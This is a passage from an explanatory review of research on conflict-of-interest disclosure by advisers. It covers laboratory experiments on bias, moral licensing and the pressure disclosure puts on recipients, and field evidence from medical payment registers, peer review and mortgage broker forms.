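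| | Bias in advice | Investor's error | Investor's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure, no punishment | 20 | 22 | $9.30 |
| No disclosure, punishment possible | 20 | 23 | $10.20 |
| Disclosure, no punishment | 15 | 22 | $11.20 |
| Disclosure, punishment possible | 10 | 14 | $13.40 |

*Averages from Church and Kuang. Bias is the distance from 38, and error is the distance from 32.*

Disclosure combined with the option to punish halved the bias and made investors' guesses clearly more accurate. Disclosure alone didn't reliably reduce bias, but it didn't increase it. Church and Kuang think advisers didn't bias their advice more because a suspicious investor could refuse to invest. Without the option to punish, 22% of investors who knew about the conflict refused, compared with none of those who didn't know. The threat of punishment seems to have mattered more than its use, since only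 15% of investors with both protections chose to punish.

In Christopher Koch and Carsten Schmidt's 2010 experiment, where advisers had a reputation to protect, disclosure reduced bias. According to Cain and Banker, the advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range, and recipients received feedback after each round.

The effect of disclosure may also depend on professional norms. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, ran experiments with real money at stake and found that disclosure lowered bias in settings where advisers thought the norm was to put clients first, but raised it where they thought everyone looked after themselves. Sah's explanation is that disclosing a conflict reminds advisers of whichever norm they think applies. On this account, a doctor who tells a patient about a manufacturer's payment is also reminded of the duty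 to put patients first, whereas a similar disclosure may only remind a salesperson to sell.

### Provable lies and deniable bias

Cain and Banker reply that these successes depend on advisers clearly lying, which is unrealistic. Church and Kuang's advisers knew the number was between 26 and 50, so a suggestion of 58 could not be an honest mistake, and the experimenters imposed the fine automatically once the investor asked for it. In Koch and Schmidt's experiment, feedback often made it obvious that the adviser had knowingly given a false figure. A recipient who also learns that the adviser profits from high estimates has good reason to disregard the advice.

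Outside the laboratory, bias is seldom so easy to prove. Cain and Banker give the example of doctors who had business ties to opioid makers and prescribed too many of those companies' drugs. Many probably believed the drugs were right for patients in pain. If such a doctor discloses the tie, the patient learns that the advice might be biased but still can't tell whether it is. Church and Kuang acknowledge that the threat of punishment would be weaker if bad advice could also result from bad luck.

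Cain co-wrote the experiments that these studies challenge, and so has a stake in the argument. Others can test it, though, because it predicts that disclosure should still backfire if advisers care about their reputation but nobody can prove that they lied.

In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a close version of that test with 72 participants. Advisers looked at photographs of two jars of coins and estimated the value of each. Recipients chose an adviser using star ratings from earlier rounds, read the estimates and picked a jar. An adviser earned 75 cents whenever a recipient chose them, and another 50 cents if the recipient then picked Jar A. Recipients later learned the value of the jar they had picked but only the approximate value of the other, so they could never be sure that an adviser had misled them.

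One extra star in an adviser's rating made a recipient about 32% more likely to choose that adviser. Advisers showed no bias towards Jar A when recipients didn't know about the bonus, but when recipients did know, advisers valued the same jar about 52 cents higher if it was Jar A than if it was Jar B. Recipients who knew about the bonus were also somewhat more likely to pick Jar A after seeing the same estimates, possibly because they wanted to help the adviser.

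Cain and Banker's argument predicts this, but the effect was small, about 3% of a jar's value, and some of the statistical tests were borderline. Advisers also earned more from being chosen than from steering the recipient, so they had a reason to protect their reputation. Deck and Tracy didn't compare deniable bias with provable lies in the same experiment, so other differences between their design and Koch and Schmidt's could explain the opposite results.

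Advisers in the dot experiment knew the exact answer, so every inflated figure was a deliberate lie, and disclosure still made them lie more. They dealt anonymously with a recipient who could neither check the figure nor punish them. The chance of being caught therefore seems to be what makes disclosure work, whether or not the adviser is sincere.

The experiments that found harm are also a poor model of sincere bias. In the house-price task, advisers with a conflict privately gave nearly the same estimates as honest advisers, about $203,000 to $204,000. The advisers with a conflict knew they were exaggerating, even if nobody could have proved it. A doctor who honestly believes in the sponsor's drug isn't knowingly exaggerating, so it isn't clear what disclosure would make the doctor feel free to do. Cain and Banker suggest that such a doctor might unintentionally show less self-restraint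 after disclosing. That is plausible, but neither they nor their critics measured it.

Sah's result on norms also partly holds up. Cain and Banker object that in some of Sah's designs, advisers in the medical setting knew that the option they recommended was worse, while those in the financial setting could be unsure. In Sah's later designs, advisers in both settings knew, and disclosure still reduced bias when medical norms applied. Cain and Banker accept this as evidence about deliberate lying. Some real advisers do lie, so it is still useful to know that disclosure can restrain them, especially where a regulator or a court can check what they said.

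### When advisers can avoid the conflict

In all these experiments, the advisers could not avoid their conflict. A doctor can turn down speaking fees, and two further experiments by Sah and Loewenstein gave advisers a similar choice. Both used the dot grid again, with 455 filled dots. Advisers could choose to earn $5 if the recipient's answer was within 10 of the truth, or $10 if it was at least 100 too high.

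When recipients would not find out about the choice, 63% of advisers accepted the conflict, compared with 33% when advisers knew they would have to disclose it. With disclosure, the average advice was 8 dots too high instead of 62. The share of recipients who got the answer right rose from 14% to 35%, and recipients' average earnings rose from 71 cents to $1.73. Advisers who turned down the conflict earned less than those who accepted it. Most of those who turned it down gave an ethical reason, although that is also the reason people would prefer to give.

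The next experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, produced a similar result and added a group who could decide whether to disclose. When the conflict would stay hidden, 39% of advisers accepted it, compared with 16% when they had to disclose it and 24% when disclosure was optional. About half of the recipients in each disclosure group got the answer right, compared with 30% in the group without disclosure. In the optional group, all the advisers who had turned down the conflict disclosed that they had, and just over half of those who had accepted it disclosed it.

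Optional disclosure may work less well outside the laboratory, because recipients in this experiment were told when an adviser had chosen not to disclose. People don't always notice a missing disclosure on their own. Sah and Loewenstein cite research on films that studios release without showing them to critics first. These films earn more than films with bad reviews, because some filmgoers don't guess why there are no reviews.

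Disclosure protected recipients in these experiments mainly by reducing the number of conflicts. In the alumni experiment, advisers who accepted the conflict inflated the figure by about 145 dots whether or not they had to disclose the conflict. Their recipients earned an average of 36 cents with mandatory disclosure and 52 cents without it. Only 14 advisers accepted the conflict under mandatory disclosure, so the comparison is rough, but it provides no evidence that knowing about the conflict protected their recipients.

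However, those advisers didn't exaggerate more after disclosing, and neither did those who accepted the conflict in the earlier choice experiment. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that disclosure makes people feel less licensed to exaggerate when they chose the conflict themselves. If so, licensing may explain more of the original effect than strategic exaggeration does, since these advisers had just as much reason to expect their advice to be discounted. The evidence for this is weak, because people who accept a conflict they must disclose probably differ from those who accept one they can hide.

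Turning down the conflict also cost advisers fairly little in these experiments, because they could still earn $5 for helping the recipient get the right answer. A doctor who gives up speaking fees gets no such payment for good advice. Other conflicts are part of the job. For example, a surgeon who earns more by operating can't avoid the conflict unless the hospital changes how it pays.

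## Experiments on people who are told of a conflict

When a surgeon tells a patient that they earn more by operating, the patient still has to be willing to turn the advice down, often in person. Recipients in the coin experiment did not have this problem, because they read their advice on a shuffled form and could ignore it without offending anyone.

In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) had recipients answer the adviser face to face. They recruited 240 members of the public at a truck parked in Pittsburgh and paired them with strangers. The recipient in each pair chose between two dice, each with its own list of six prizes. Die A's list included a $20 Amazon voucher, while nothing on Die B's list was worth more than about $5. In a pilot survey, 98% of people preferred Die A.

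The adviser gave the recipient a written recommendation and both prize lists, so the recipient knew as much about the prizes as the adviser did. The recipient then circled a choice while the adviser watched. Some advisers earned a roll of their own regardless of the recipient's choice. The others had a conflict of interest, because they earned a roll only if the recipient chose Die B. In half of the groups with a conflict, advisers did not mention it, and in the other half they copied out a statement disclosing it.

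Most advisers with a conflict recommended the worse die, whether or not they disclosed. Among recipients who got that advice, 81% followed it when the adviser disclosed the conflict, compared with 53% when the adviser did not. Yet recipients who saw the disclosure trusted the advice less and were less pleased with their choice.

The experiment also produced a hint of moral licensing. Advisers whose recipient chose Die B could then roll either die themselves, in private. Of those who had disclosed, 62% took the better die, compared with 33% of those who had not. Sah and colleagues suspect that the advisers who had not disclosed were trying to persuade themselves that their advice had been sound. In a repeat with bigger prizes, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

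### Why people follow advice they distrust

Sah and colleagues call this combination of lower trust and greater pressure to comply "the burden of disclosure." Part of the pressure comes from reluctance to deny the adviser a reward. An adviser who says "I get a prize if you choose B" means it as a warning, but the recipient may hear a request. Sah and colleagues compare this to meeting a panhandler. Many people who give when asked directly would have crossed the street to avoid being asked.

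The other part is insinuation anxiety, a recipient's worry that rejecting advice will look like an accusation of bias. A patient could decline to join a clinical trial for many reasons, such as a dislike of risk, but once the doctor has mentioned a referral fee, refusing may seem to suggest that the doctor is corrupt. Which pressure matters more probably depends on the setting. Few patients feel they owe their doctor extra income, but many would hate to insult one. Used-car buyers may feel more pressure to help the salesman earn money than to avoid insulting him, since he already knows that customers don't trust him.

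*The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes a test of these pressures on a ferry between Long Island and Connecticut. A man offered about 250 passengers $5 to fill in a short survey, then let them swap the money for a lottery that paid between $0 and $10. When he made no recommendation, 8% chose the lottery. When he recommended it, 20% did. When he also mentioned that he would get a small bonus if they chose it, 42% did, although they trusted him less.

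The effect came from women. After the disclosure, 47% of women chose the lottery, compared with 15% of those who heard only the recommendation. The figures for men were 29% and 32%. The researchers hadn't predicted this difference and can't explain it. The same man played the adviser throughout. Women who heard about the bonus also reported more insinuation anxiety and more pressure to help him, while men reported no increase in either.

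The ferry experiment is better evidence of pressure than of harm. The lottery paid $4.72 on average, so choosing it cost a passenger an average of only 28 cents. Passengers didn't know the average payout, so some may have thought the lottery was a fair gamble. In the dice experiment, recipients could see that they were taking the worse option.

In experiments where people imagined being patients, disclosure made them more anxious but no more likely to follow the doctor's advice. In one, people listened to a recording of a doctor recommending a clinical trial. Those who also heard him disclose that the drug's maker would pay a referral fee trusted him less and worried more about seeming to accuse him, but they were about as willing to join the trial as those who heard no disclosure. In two further experiments of this kind, disclosure made people less willing to follow the advice.

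One of those experiments compared a doctor who would gain a little from the patient's agreement with one who would gain a lot. Listeners lost about the same amount of trust in each. If people react to the existence of a conflict but not its size, they can't correct for it by the right amount. The experiment was a weak test of this, though, because other listeners had rated the two conflicts fairly similarly, at 5.4 and 5.8 on a seven-point scale.

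### What relieves the pressure

Sah and colleagues varied the dice experiment to see what would reduce the pressure. Bigger prizes didn't reduce it, and neither did giving the adviser private knowledge of one prize on each list. Letting recipients decide alone reduced it only partly.

| Setting | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed by the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 53% | 81% |
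| Bigger prizes | 36% | 82% |
| Adviser knew more than the recipient | 64% | 87% |
| Recipient chose in front of the adviser | 28% | 88% |
| The same recipients, after a chance to revise alone | 28% | 50% |
| Recipient chose alone from the start | 15% | 59% |

*Share of recipients who followed advice to take the worse die, from Sah and colleagues.*

When recipients could revise their choice after the adviser had left, 43% of those who had followed the advice after a disclosure switched to the better die, compared with none of those who did not know about the conflict. This suggests that many recipients had followed the advice only because the adviser was watching.

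Privacy didn't remove the effect completely. Recipients who chose alone from the start were still about four times as likely to take the worse die if the adviser had disclosed a conflict. Some of the pressure may have remained because they knew the adviser would learn their choice a few days later from whether a $5 voucher arrived.

Ordinary generosity could also explain part of it. At the gift cards' face value, choosing Die B in the original experiment cost the recipient about $2.50 on average and gave the adviser a roll worth about $5. A kind person might accept that trade. Sah and colleagues doubt this explanation, because recipients who saw the disclosure liked their advisers slightly less and were less happy with their choice. But neither difference was clear in the later experiments that compared disclosure with silence.

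Disclosure by a third party worked better than disclosure by the adviser. In another version of the experiment, some recipients learned of the conflict from a note in their instructions. The note said the adviser didn't know they had this information, or asked them not to mention it. In the first such test, 52% of these recipients followed the bad advice, compared with 84% of those whose adviser disclosed the conflict in person. Trust in the advice was similarly low in both groups.

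A larger test varied who disclosed the conflict and whether the adviser knew about the disclosure. When advisers disclosed it in person, 92% of recipients followed the bad advice. When a note from the experimenters disclosed it and said that the adviser knew about the note, 72% did. When the note said that the adviser didn't know, 47% did. Recipients evidently found it easier to reject the advice if the adviser couldn't attribute the rejection to the conflict.

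But third-party disclosure may only have undone the damage. After reading a note, 52% of people followed bad advice, compared with 53% of those in the original experiment who knew nothing of the conflict. The comparison is rough because the prizes differed slightly and the third-party experiments had no group without disclosure. Still, these results give no good evidence that the note protected people better than no disclosure would have. About half of the people who read it took the worse die even though they could see both lists, knew the adviser had a reason to mislead them and believed the adviser wouldn't know why they refused.

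### When disclosure makes an adviser seem more expert

In the dice and ferry experiments, disclosure lowered trust. In some other settings it raised trust, because people took it as a sign that the adviser knew the subject well (the expertise cue).

The best-known example concerns men with early prostate cancer, which usually grows slowly. Surgery and radiation have similar survival rates, but specialists tend to favour the treatment they provide. University of Utah Health's *When Doctors Admit Bias, Patients Are More Likely to Trust Them* (2016) cites a survey in which 79% of surgeons said they would choose surgery for themselves, while 92% of radiation oncologists would choose radiation. Some surgeons admit to this bias.

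In *Effect of physician disclosure of specialty bias on patient trust*, Sah, Fagerlin and Ubel (2016) studied recorded consultations at Veterans Affairs hospitals. Of the 35 patients whose surgeon acknowledged a bias towards surgery, 25 (71%) chose surgery, compared with 47 of the 184 (26%) whose surgeon did not acknowledge one. The two groups' preferences for surgery had not differed significantly beforehand, and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as cancer stage.

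These consultations can't show that the disclosure caused the difference, because the surgeons decided whom to tell. They also recommended surgery more strongly when they disclosed their bias. A surgeon who felt sure that an operation was right for a particular man might have both argued harder for it and disclosed the bias, and that patient might have chosen surgery even without the disclosure. The study also can't show that the disclosure harmed anyone, because nobody knows which of these men would have done better with another treatment.

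To isolate the effect of disclosure, Sah and colleagues randomly assigned 447 men without prostate cancer to watch one of two versions of a video. An actor playing a surgeon described surgery and radiation, and in one version he also disclosed his bias. Among men who saw the disclosure, 74% chose surgery, compared with about 65% of the others. They had noticed the warning, since 66% thought the surgeon was biased, compared with 40% of the others. They also trusted his expertise more, which statistically accounted for their greater willingness to choose surgery.

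The wording of the disclosure may have produced some of that trust. The actor admitted his bias and then reminded viewers that, as a surgeon, he knew more about surgery than about radiation. The line came from a real consultation, but it combines a warning with a claim to expertise. A surgeon who said only "I'm biased towards surgery" might have had a different effect.

In *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018) found a similar pattern when the conflict was financial. They showed people aged 18 to 24 a real blog post that gave tips for making a small flat seem bigger and praised Apartment Guide, a website for renters. Some readers also saw a notice in large, bold type saying that the company had paid the blogger to review its site. Those readers were more inclined to follow the blogger's advice, share the post and click through to the website.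 They also rated her as more expert, perhaps because they assumed that a company would pay only someone who knew the subject.

Fewer than half of these readers could recall the disclosure, even though it was hard to miss. Sah and colleagues think that people who are focused on a post's main content take in a disclosure without considering it, and pick up only the impression that the blogger is a professional. In a further experiment, they had some readers write down their thoughts about the disclosure. This made the post less persuasive, but often only reduced its persuasiveness to about the level it had with no disclosure. Readers saw the blogger as more biased only if they had done this exercise.

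That fits the research on forewarning, where people also had to think to resist persuasion. It means that even careful readers got little protection. The surgeon video fits the explanation less well, because many viewers noticed the bias and still chose surgery more often. People can recognise that an adviser favours one option and believe he favours it because he knows best.

Sah and colleagues also examined more than 150,000 posts from 99 leading fashion and beauty blogs. Only 346 disclosed a conflict, and readers' comments on those posts were more positive than comments on the rest. Sponsored posts may differ in other ways, such as covering more popular products, and readers who dislike advertising may leave without commenting. Readers may sometimes take a disclosure as a sign of expertise, but sponsorship notices usually lowered people's opinion of the source in the studies that Eisend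 and colleagues pooled.

### Discounting good advice

In the experiments where disclosure made people follow bad advice more often, they would have done better to discount the advice more. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, studied what happens when the advice is good. Recipients chose online between two "investment portfolios", which were dice lotteries worth $17 and $13 on average. The adviser recommended the better one in writing. In the disclosure group, the adviser also disclosed a $10 bonus for the adviser if the recipient chose it. The advice served both of them, so recipients should have taken it.

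Among the 374 participants, 93% of those who saw no disclosure took the better portfolio, compared with 85% of those who saw one. The share who wanted a different adviser next time was 14% without a disclosure and 33% with one. Some participants could see every possible outcome of both lotteries and didn't need advice, so the bonus should not have affected their choice. Yet 13% of them picked the worse portfolio after a disclosure, compared with 4% without one. Sah and Feiler suggest that some people were willing to lose money to punish the adviser.

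They call the loss of trust the disclosure penalty and argue that it comes from a judgment about character. People wonder what sort of adviser would have such a conflict, and even good advice doesn't fully reassure them. In a second experiment, 164 students received good advice and then chose between a guaranteed payment and whatever share of $10 the adviser had set aside for them. Students who had seen no disclosure were willing to rely on the adviser once the guaranteed payment fell to about $3.69, compared with about $3.13 for those who had seen one. In a third experiment, making the disclosure sound voluntary didn't prevent the penalty.

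Recipients responded more sensibly when the adviser had something to lose by giving good advice. In a fourth experiment, with 541 participants, advisers had a chance of a bonus only if they recommended the worse portfolio. When they recommended it, disclosure raised the share of recipients who wanted a new adviser from 32% to 56%. When they recommended the better one, disclosure barely changed the share, which was 19% without it and 20% with it.

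Recipients showed discernment, at least in whom they trusted. They couldn't see all the outcomes, but they knew from the disclosure which recommendation would benefit the adviser, so they could check whether the advice served the adviser's interest or went against it. But an adviser who knows that recipients reason this way could recommend something worse just to look selfless. Sah and Feiler raise this possibility but didn't test it.

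They use the term "altruistic signal" for the credit an adviser earns by visibly giving up a reward. They attribute the similar rates of 19% and 20% to this signal and the disclosure penalty cancelling out. To check, in a fifth experiment they told some recipients that the researchers had assigned the bonus and the adviser had no say in it. Only 7% of this group wanted a new adviser, compared with 18% after an ordinary disclosure and 14% after none. This group also rated the adviser as more trustworthy than the other two groups did.

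The last experiment used a medical case based on a real visit to an emergency room. Participants imagined asking for a neck scan for their daughter after a minor car accident, and the doctor advised against it because of the radiation. Some participants also read that the doctor, like those at most hospitals, received a payment for each scan. These participants trusted the doctor more and were more willing to listen to that doctor again. Disclosure helps honest advisers show their honesty when, as here, their advice goes against their financial interest. The same disclosure from a doctor who recommended the scan would probably have reduced trust.

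### Strangers, small prizes and imagined patients

Most of these results come from brief encounters between strangers with only a few dollars at stake, or from people imagining themselves as patients. Each of these conditions could distort the results, and not always in the same direction.

The stakes in these experiments were small, which limits what they show. It is reasonable to give up $2.50 to avoid an awkward moment, but not to have an unnecessary operation. Sah and colleagues tried to address this by doubling the gap between the dice, so that choosing the worse one cost about $5 on average. Recipients who saw a disclosure followed bad advice as often as with the smaller gap. This supports the result, but $5 is still very little compared with what people can lose from a poor medical or financial decision, and it would be unethical to run an experiment that pressures people into serious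 losses.

Real stakes could also increase the pressure. An adviser who stands to earn thousands of dollars may push harder than one hoping for a gift card, and a patient who has seen the same doctor for years has more to lose by offending them. But a long relationship might also make it easier to disagree, or lead the patient to dismiss the disclosure. *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (2021) reports a trial in which a hospital mailed patients letters about doctors' industry payments, and trust hardly changed.

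Imagined scenarios have a different problem. Someone listening to a recorded doctor at home can say "I'd refuse" without the embarrassment of refusing someone in person. This may be why disclosure made people less willing to follow advice in some of the scenarios but more willing on the ferry. The scenarios also involved doctors and health rather than a stranger and a lottery, which could also explain the difference. The surgeon consultations avoided both problems because the patients and decisions were real, but the researchers couldn't control who heard a disclosure.

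The burden of disclosure should therefore be greatest where people must answer an adviser in person, and smaller where they can close a leaflet or web page without explaining themselves. Whether people feel this pressure towards a machine is a separate question. The expertise cue and the disclosure penalty don't require a person in the room, since participants read the blog post and chose between the portfolios on a screen.

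## Trials and records of real disclosure rules in medicine and lending

*Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* reports a trial of 1,903 patients at a large US hospital in 2015 and 2016. Each had an appointment with a doctor who had earned more than $20,000 from industry in the previous year. The researchers randomly assigned patients to get either the usual appointment reminder letter or one that also disclosed the doctor's financial ties. Patients could read the letter at home with nobody waiting for an answer, which should make it one of the easier disclosures to act on.

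The trial's registration, which MedPath reproduces, names the hospital as the Cleveland Clinic and lists four versions of the disclosure. One explained the risks of such ties, one the benefits, one both, and one neither. *Clinician Conflicts of Interest at the Cleveland Clinic* describes the clinic's rules, which require doctors to get approval for any outside relationship that pays them more than $20,000 a year. The letters therefore concerned ties large enough to require the hospital's approval.

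Patients who got a disclosure letter knew significantly more about their doctors' financial relationships than those who didn't, but they did not miss or cancel more appointments. Among the 867 patients who saw the doctor and completed a survey, trust in the doctor and the hospital did not differ significantly between the groups. Explaining the risks or benefits made no detectable difference either.

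The design gave disclosure a good chance to work. The letter came from the hospital rather than the doctor, which should have reduced insinuation anxiety, and patients learned of the conflict before they heard any advice.

The trial's main weakness is that its attendance and trust scores would not show whether patients asked harder questions about a sponsored drug. Cancelling an appointment is a drastic response to a letter about consulting fees, and a sensible patient might ask those questions while still keeping the appointment and trusting the doctor. The researchers conclude that the letters work as education but that patients can't be relied on to use the information to adjust for a doctor's bias.

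In an earlier trial, patients of two large medical groups, in the Los Angeles and Boston areas, received letters about how doctors are paid. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Disclosing doctor incentives could help boost patient trust* reports that patients' knowledge improved, their trust in their doctors didn't suffer, and their loyalty to the group grew. *‘You feel like you’ve been duped’*, a British study of doctors' declarations, describes a US letter trial in which patients became more confident that they could judge how a conflict might affect their care. About a fifth of those who remembered the letter three months later said they trusted their doctor more. The patients' added confidence is a little worrying, because these results include no evidence that their judgment improved.

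### A public register that few patients consult

Few patients get such a letter. In the United States, the main source of information about payments to doctors is Open Payments, a public website that Congress created through the Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010. Since August 2013, drug and device companies have had to report almost every payment or gift worth $10 or more to a doctor or teaching hospital. The latest annual total, for 2025, was $14.7 billion (Catherman, *Pharma companies paid providers $14.7 billion in 2025*).

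Few US patients look up whether their doctors take money from industry. Kanter, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians*, cite surveys in which fewer than 5% of US adults knew about their doctors' payments or had used the website that discloses them. In their own survey, about 3% of people said they knew whether their doctor had taken industry money, although about 65% of patients were seeing a doctor who had.

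The register may still have affected patients who never opened it. Kanter and colleagues surveyed 1,388 adults, all of whom had kept the same doctor, around the time of the first data release in September 2014 and again two years later. Massachusetts, Minnesota and Vermont already had disclosure laws, so their residents served as a comparison group. Trust in people's own doctors, on a scale from 5 to 25, fell by 0.56 points more in the other states than in those three, or 2.7% of the starting average of 20.5. Trust in the medical profession started lower, at about 15, and fell by 0.35 points.

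Few people knew about payments to their own doctor, so Kanter and colleagues suspect that news coverage caused the decline. Reporters concentrated on the few doctors who received very large sums, while the median doctor on the register got $201 in 2015. A patient who read that companies pay doctors millions had a vague reason to distrust every doctor, including those who took nothing.

That interpretation goes slightly further than the data. Kanter and colleagues accounted for what patients knew about payments, but not for whether their doctors had received any. Most patients couldn't tell whether their doctor had been paid, so the researchers infer that unpaid doctors lost trust too. The comparison group was also small, at 144 people, and something else could have affected trust differently in those three states.

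The drop doesn't necessarily contradict the Cleveland Clinic result. A survey of 867 patients, split into five groups, could easily miss a change of that size. If both results are right, a letter about a patient's own highly paid doctor had no large effect on trust, while a register that almost nobody read slightly reduced trust in doctors generally.

### Doctors and peer reviewers as readers

Doctors should be better than patients at judging a conflict of interest in medical research, because they can also judge the research. Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues tested this in *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures* (2012). They gave 269 specialists in internal medicine short summaries of clinical trials of three invented drugs. They randomly varied what the summary said about funding and how rigorous each trial was, for example by changing its size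 and how many patients dropped out.

The doctors could tell strong trials from weak ones, and were more willing to prescribe a drug when the evidence for it was better. They also had less confidence in industry-funded trials, but Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that they marked these trials down by similar amounts whether the trials were good or bad. Kesselheim and colleagues thought this was a mistake, because a trial's credibility should depend mainly on its methods.

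The doctors may have been right to discount strong and weak trials by the same amount. A careful trial can still make a sponsor's drug look better than it is, for instance by comparing it with too low a dose of a rival. Industry-funded trials are more likely to favour the sponsor even when researchers account for study quality. If the remaining bias is similar in strong and weak trials, the correction formula subtracts the same amount from both. The funding statement made the doctors more cautious, but because the drugs were invented, there was no true answer to show whether it also made them more accurate.

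NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) points out that the doctors also knew the trials were fictional and that the researchers were testing their reaction to funding. Most doctors know they are supposed to be suspicious of drug-company research, and may have answered accordingly.

When readers don't know the purpose of the study, the effect is harder to find. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) took 75 real industry-funded trials with favourable conclusions and disguised the drugs. They asked 354 French general practitioners to read one summary each. A third of the doctors saw no mention of funding, a third saw the name of the company that paid, and a third saw both the company's name and which authors worked for it or had other ties to it.

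On a scale from 0 to 10, naming the funder raised the doctors' average confidence in the conclusions by 0.2 points, while naming both the funder and the authors' ties lowered it by 0.4. Both differences could be due to chance. The study could detect only a fairly large effect, and its results are consistent with a drop of up to 1.3 points after the fuller disclosure, so some doctors may well have discounted what they read. It also can't measure how well doctors distinguish biased from unbiased research, because every trial had industry funding and a favourable result.

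*Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) is the best test of how disclosure affects professional readers. It studied 838 reviewers who were deciding whether real papers deserved publication in *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. For each paper, some reviewers were emailed the authors' full disclosures within a day of receiving the manuscript and others were not, so the researchers could compare ratings of the same paper with and without disclosure.

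The disclosures had no detectable effect. On a five-point scale, the average rating was 2.74 with them and 2.70 without. Papers whose authors reported a conflict averaged 2.96 with disclosure and 2.85 without, a small difference in the opposite direction from what discounting would produce. The journal's editors had said that a difference of about 0.4 points would be enough to change a decision, and the study was easily large enough to detect one of that size.

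Inattention doesn't explain this result. In a follow-up survey, 78% of reviewers who had been sent the disclosures remembered seeing them, and reviewers were more likely to say authors had significant conflicts when the authors had reported some. Reviewers considered conflicts important and strongly believed they could correct for them. Yet when John and colleagues asked what score they would have given in the other group, their answers were on average almost identical to the scores they had actually given. Of 221 reviewers asked whether the disclosure had affected their written comments, 81% said "not at all".

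The disclosure may have made no difference for innocent reasons. The form asked about almost any outside support, and more of the papers with a reported conflict had government funding than commercial funding. A reviewer has little reason to mark down a paper because of a government grant. But the disclosure also made no difference among the 115 papers with commercial funding, although the evidence for that group is less precise. Reviewers may also have felt that they could judge the methods directly because they read the whole paper, but they can't see every way a sponsor might influence a study, since they can't see results that the authors left out.

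John and colleagues point out that nobody tells reviewers what to do with a disclosure. Reviewers could recommend rejection, check the statistics more carefully or ask for another expert, and there is no agreement on which is right. Doctors who read the invented summaries had an easier task, since they only had to say how much they believed a result. This may be another reason disclosure has more effect in experiments with fictional research than in actual reviewing.

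### A disclosure that made the cheaper loan look dearer

Unlike these studies of patients and professional readers, a study of mortgages had a correct answer against which to judge people's decisions. In *The Effect of Mortgage Broker Compensation Disclosures on Consumers and Competition*, Lacko and Pappalardo (2004) tested a rule that the US housing department had proposed in 2002. They were economists at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, whose staff had already warned that the rule might confuse borrowers.

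A mortgage broker arranges a loan that another company funds. If the borrower agrees to an interest rate above the lender's standard one, the lender pays the broker a premium. On a $100,000 loan, a broker would typically earn about $1,000 for a rate a quarter of a percentage point higher. The broker can use this money to reduce the borrower's upfront costs, or keep it. The housing department worried that brokers were steering people into expensive loans and keeping the premium, so it proposed requiring brokers to disclose the premium. Banks and other direct lenders would not have to disclose anything, even if they earned as much from an identical loan.

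Lacko and Pappalardo recruited 517 people in eight shopping malls, nearly all of whom had taken out a mortgage in the previous three years or were looking for one. Each person compared the costs of two loans, one from a broker and one from a direct lender, using forms that didn't label them as such. The broker's loan was $300 cheaper in one test and cost the same as the lender's in the other. Some people saw one of three versions of the forms that included the broker's premium, and the rest saw forms without it.

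| | Without the disclosure | With the disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the cheaper loan | about 90% | 63% to 72% |
| Would choose the cheaper loan | 85% to 94% | 60% to 70% |
| Would choose the dearer loan | 0% to 3% | 16% to 27% |
| Recognised when both loans cost the same | 95% to 99% | 49% to 57% |

*Results from Lacko and Pappalardo. Ranges cover the different versions of the form.*

The mistakes mostly went against the broker. Among people who saw the disclosure and wrongly thought one of two equal loans was cheaper, roughly three-quarters to nine-tenths picked the direct lender's. The form probably caused this. It listed a gross charge of $3,200 for the broker's loan, $2,500 more than for the lender's, and then subtracted the $2,500 premium to reach the same final charge. Someone who stopped at the first figure would wrongly reject the broker's loan as more expensive.

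This experiment is unusually direct evidence that a disclosure can harm the people it is supposed to protect, and all three versions of the disclosure did. The harm came from confusion about prices rather than misjudged advice. Participants already had the full cost of both loans, so information about the broker's premium could only distract them. The housing department hoped that real borrowers would use the information to bargain or shop around, which participants couldn't do. Lacko and Pappalardo also used shortened forms so that people would notice the premium. Fewer people would see it in a real stack of mortgage papers, so fewer would be misled.

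Only brokers had to disclose the payment. A borrower who sees a $2,500 payment on a broker's form and none on another seller's may conclude that only the broker profits from the higher rate. Lacko and Pappalardo warned that the resulting bias against brokers could weaken competition and raise prices even for people who never used one.

FTC researchers recommended telling borrowers clearly what a loan would cost, and later tested redesigned forms that did so. The FTC reported that the new forms significantly helped people recognise loan costs. Borrowers who can easily see that another loan is cheaper don't have to guess how much a broker's pay has biased a recommendation.

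### What happened to the payments

In the dot experiments, disclosure helped mainly because it led advisers to turn down conflicts of interest. Records of real payments show a similar effect, but mostly for small payments.

*Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act* (2024) used eight years of payment records from ten states and found that drug companies spent significantly less on doctors' meals after the federal law took effect. Lexchin's review, *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* (2026), reports that between 2014 and 2018 the proportion of doctors who accepted industry payments fell in every specialty, but the total value of payments stayed about the same except among primary care doctors. Payments fell for doctors who had been getting less than $50,000 a year, but stayed the same or rose for those above that level.

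A doctor gives up very little by skipping a sponsored lunch, but someone who earns $100,000 a year from consulting would give up a lot by stopping. Participants in the laboratory experiments gave up little by refusing, so the results probably apply better to lunches than to consulting contracts. Surgeons showed yet another pattern. Makers of hip and knee implants had already been disclosing payments under a 2007 legal settlement, which gave researchers a comparison group. *Impact of US industry payment disclosure laws on payments to surgeons* found that the federal law was associated with more payments, mainly for food and drink, but a lower median value.

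The details of a law may matter too. Cheng, Duan and Zhou (2025), in *From symbolism to substance*, examined state laws that predated the federal one. They credit the Massachusetts law with a 44% reduction in what four drug companies spent on doctors' travel, and conclude that the laws in Maine, Minnesota and West Virginia had negligible effects. Massachusetts published payments to named individuals and could fine companies up to $5,000 per violation, while Minnesota released its data only to people who asked by email.

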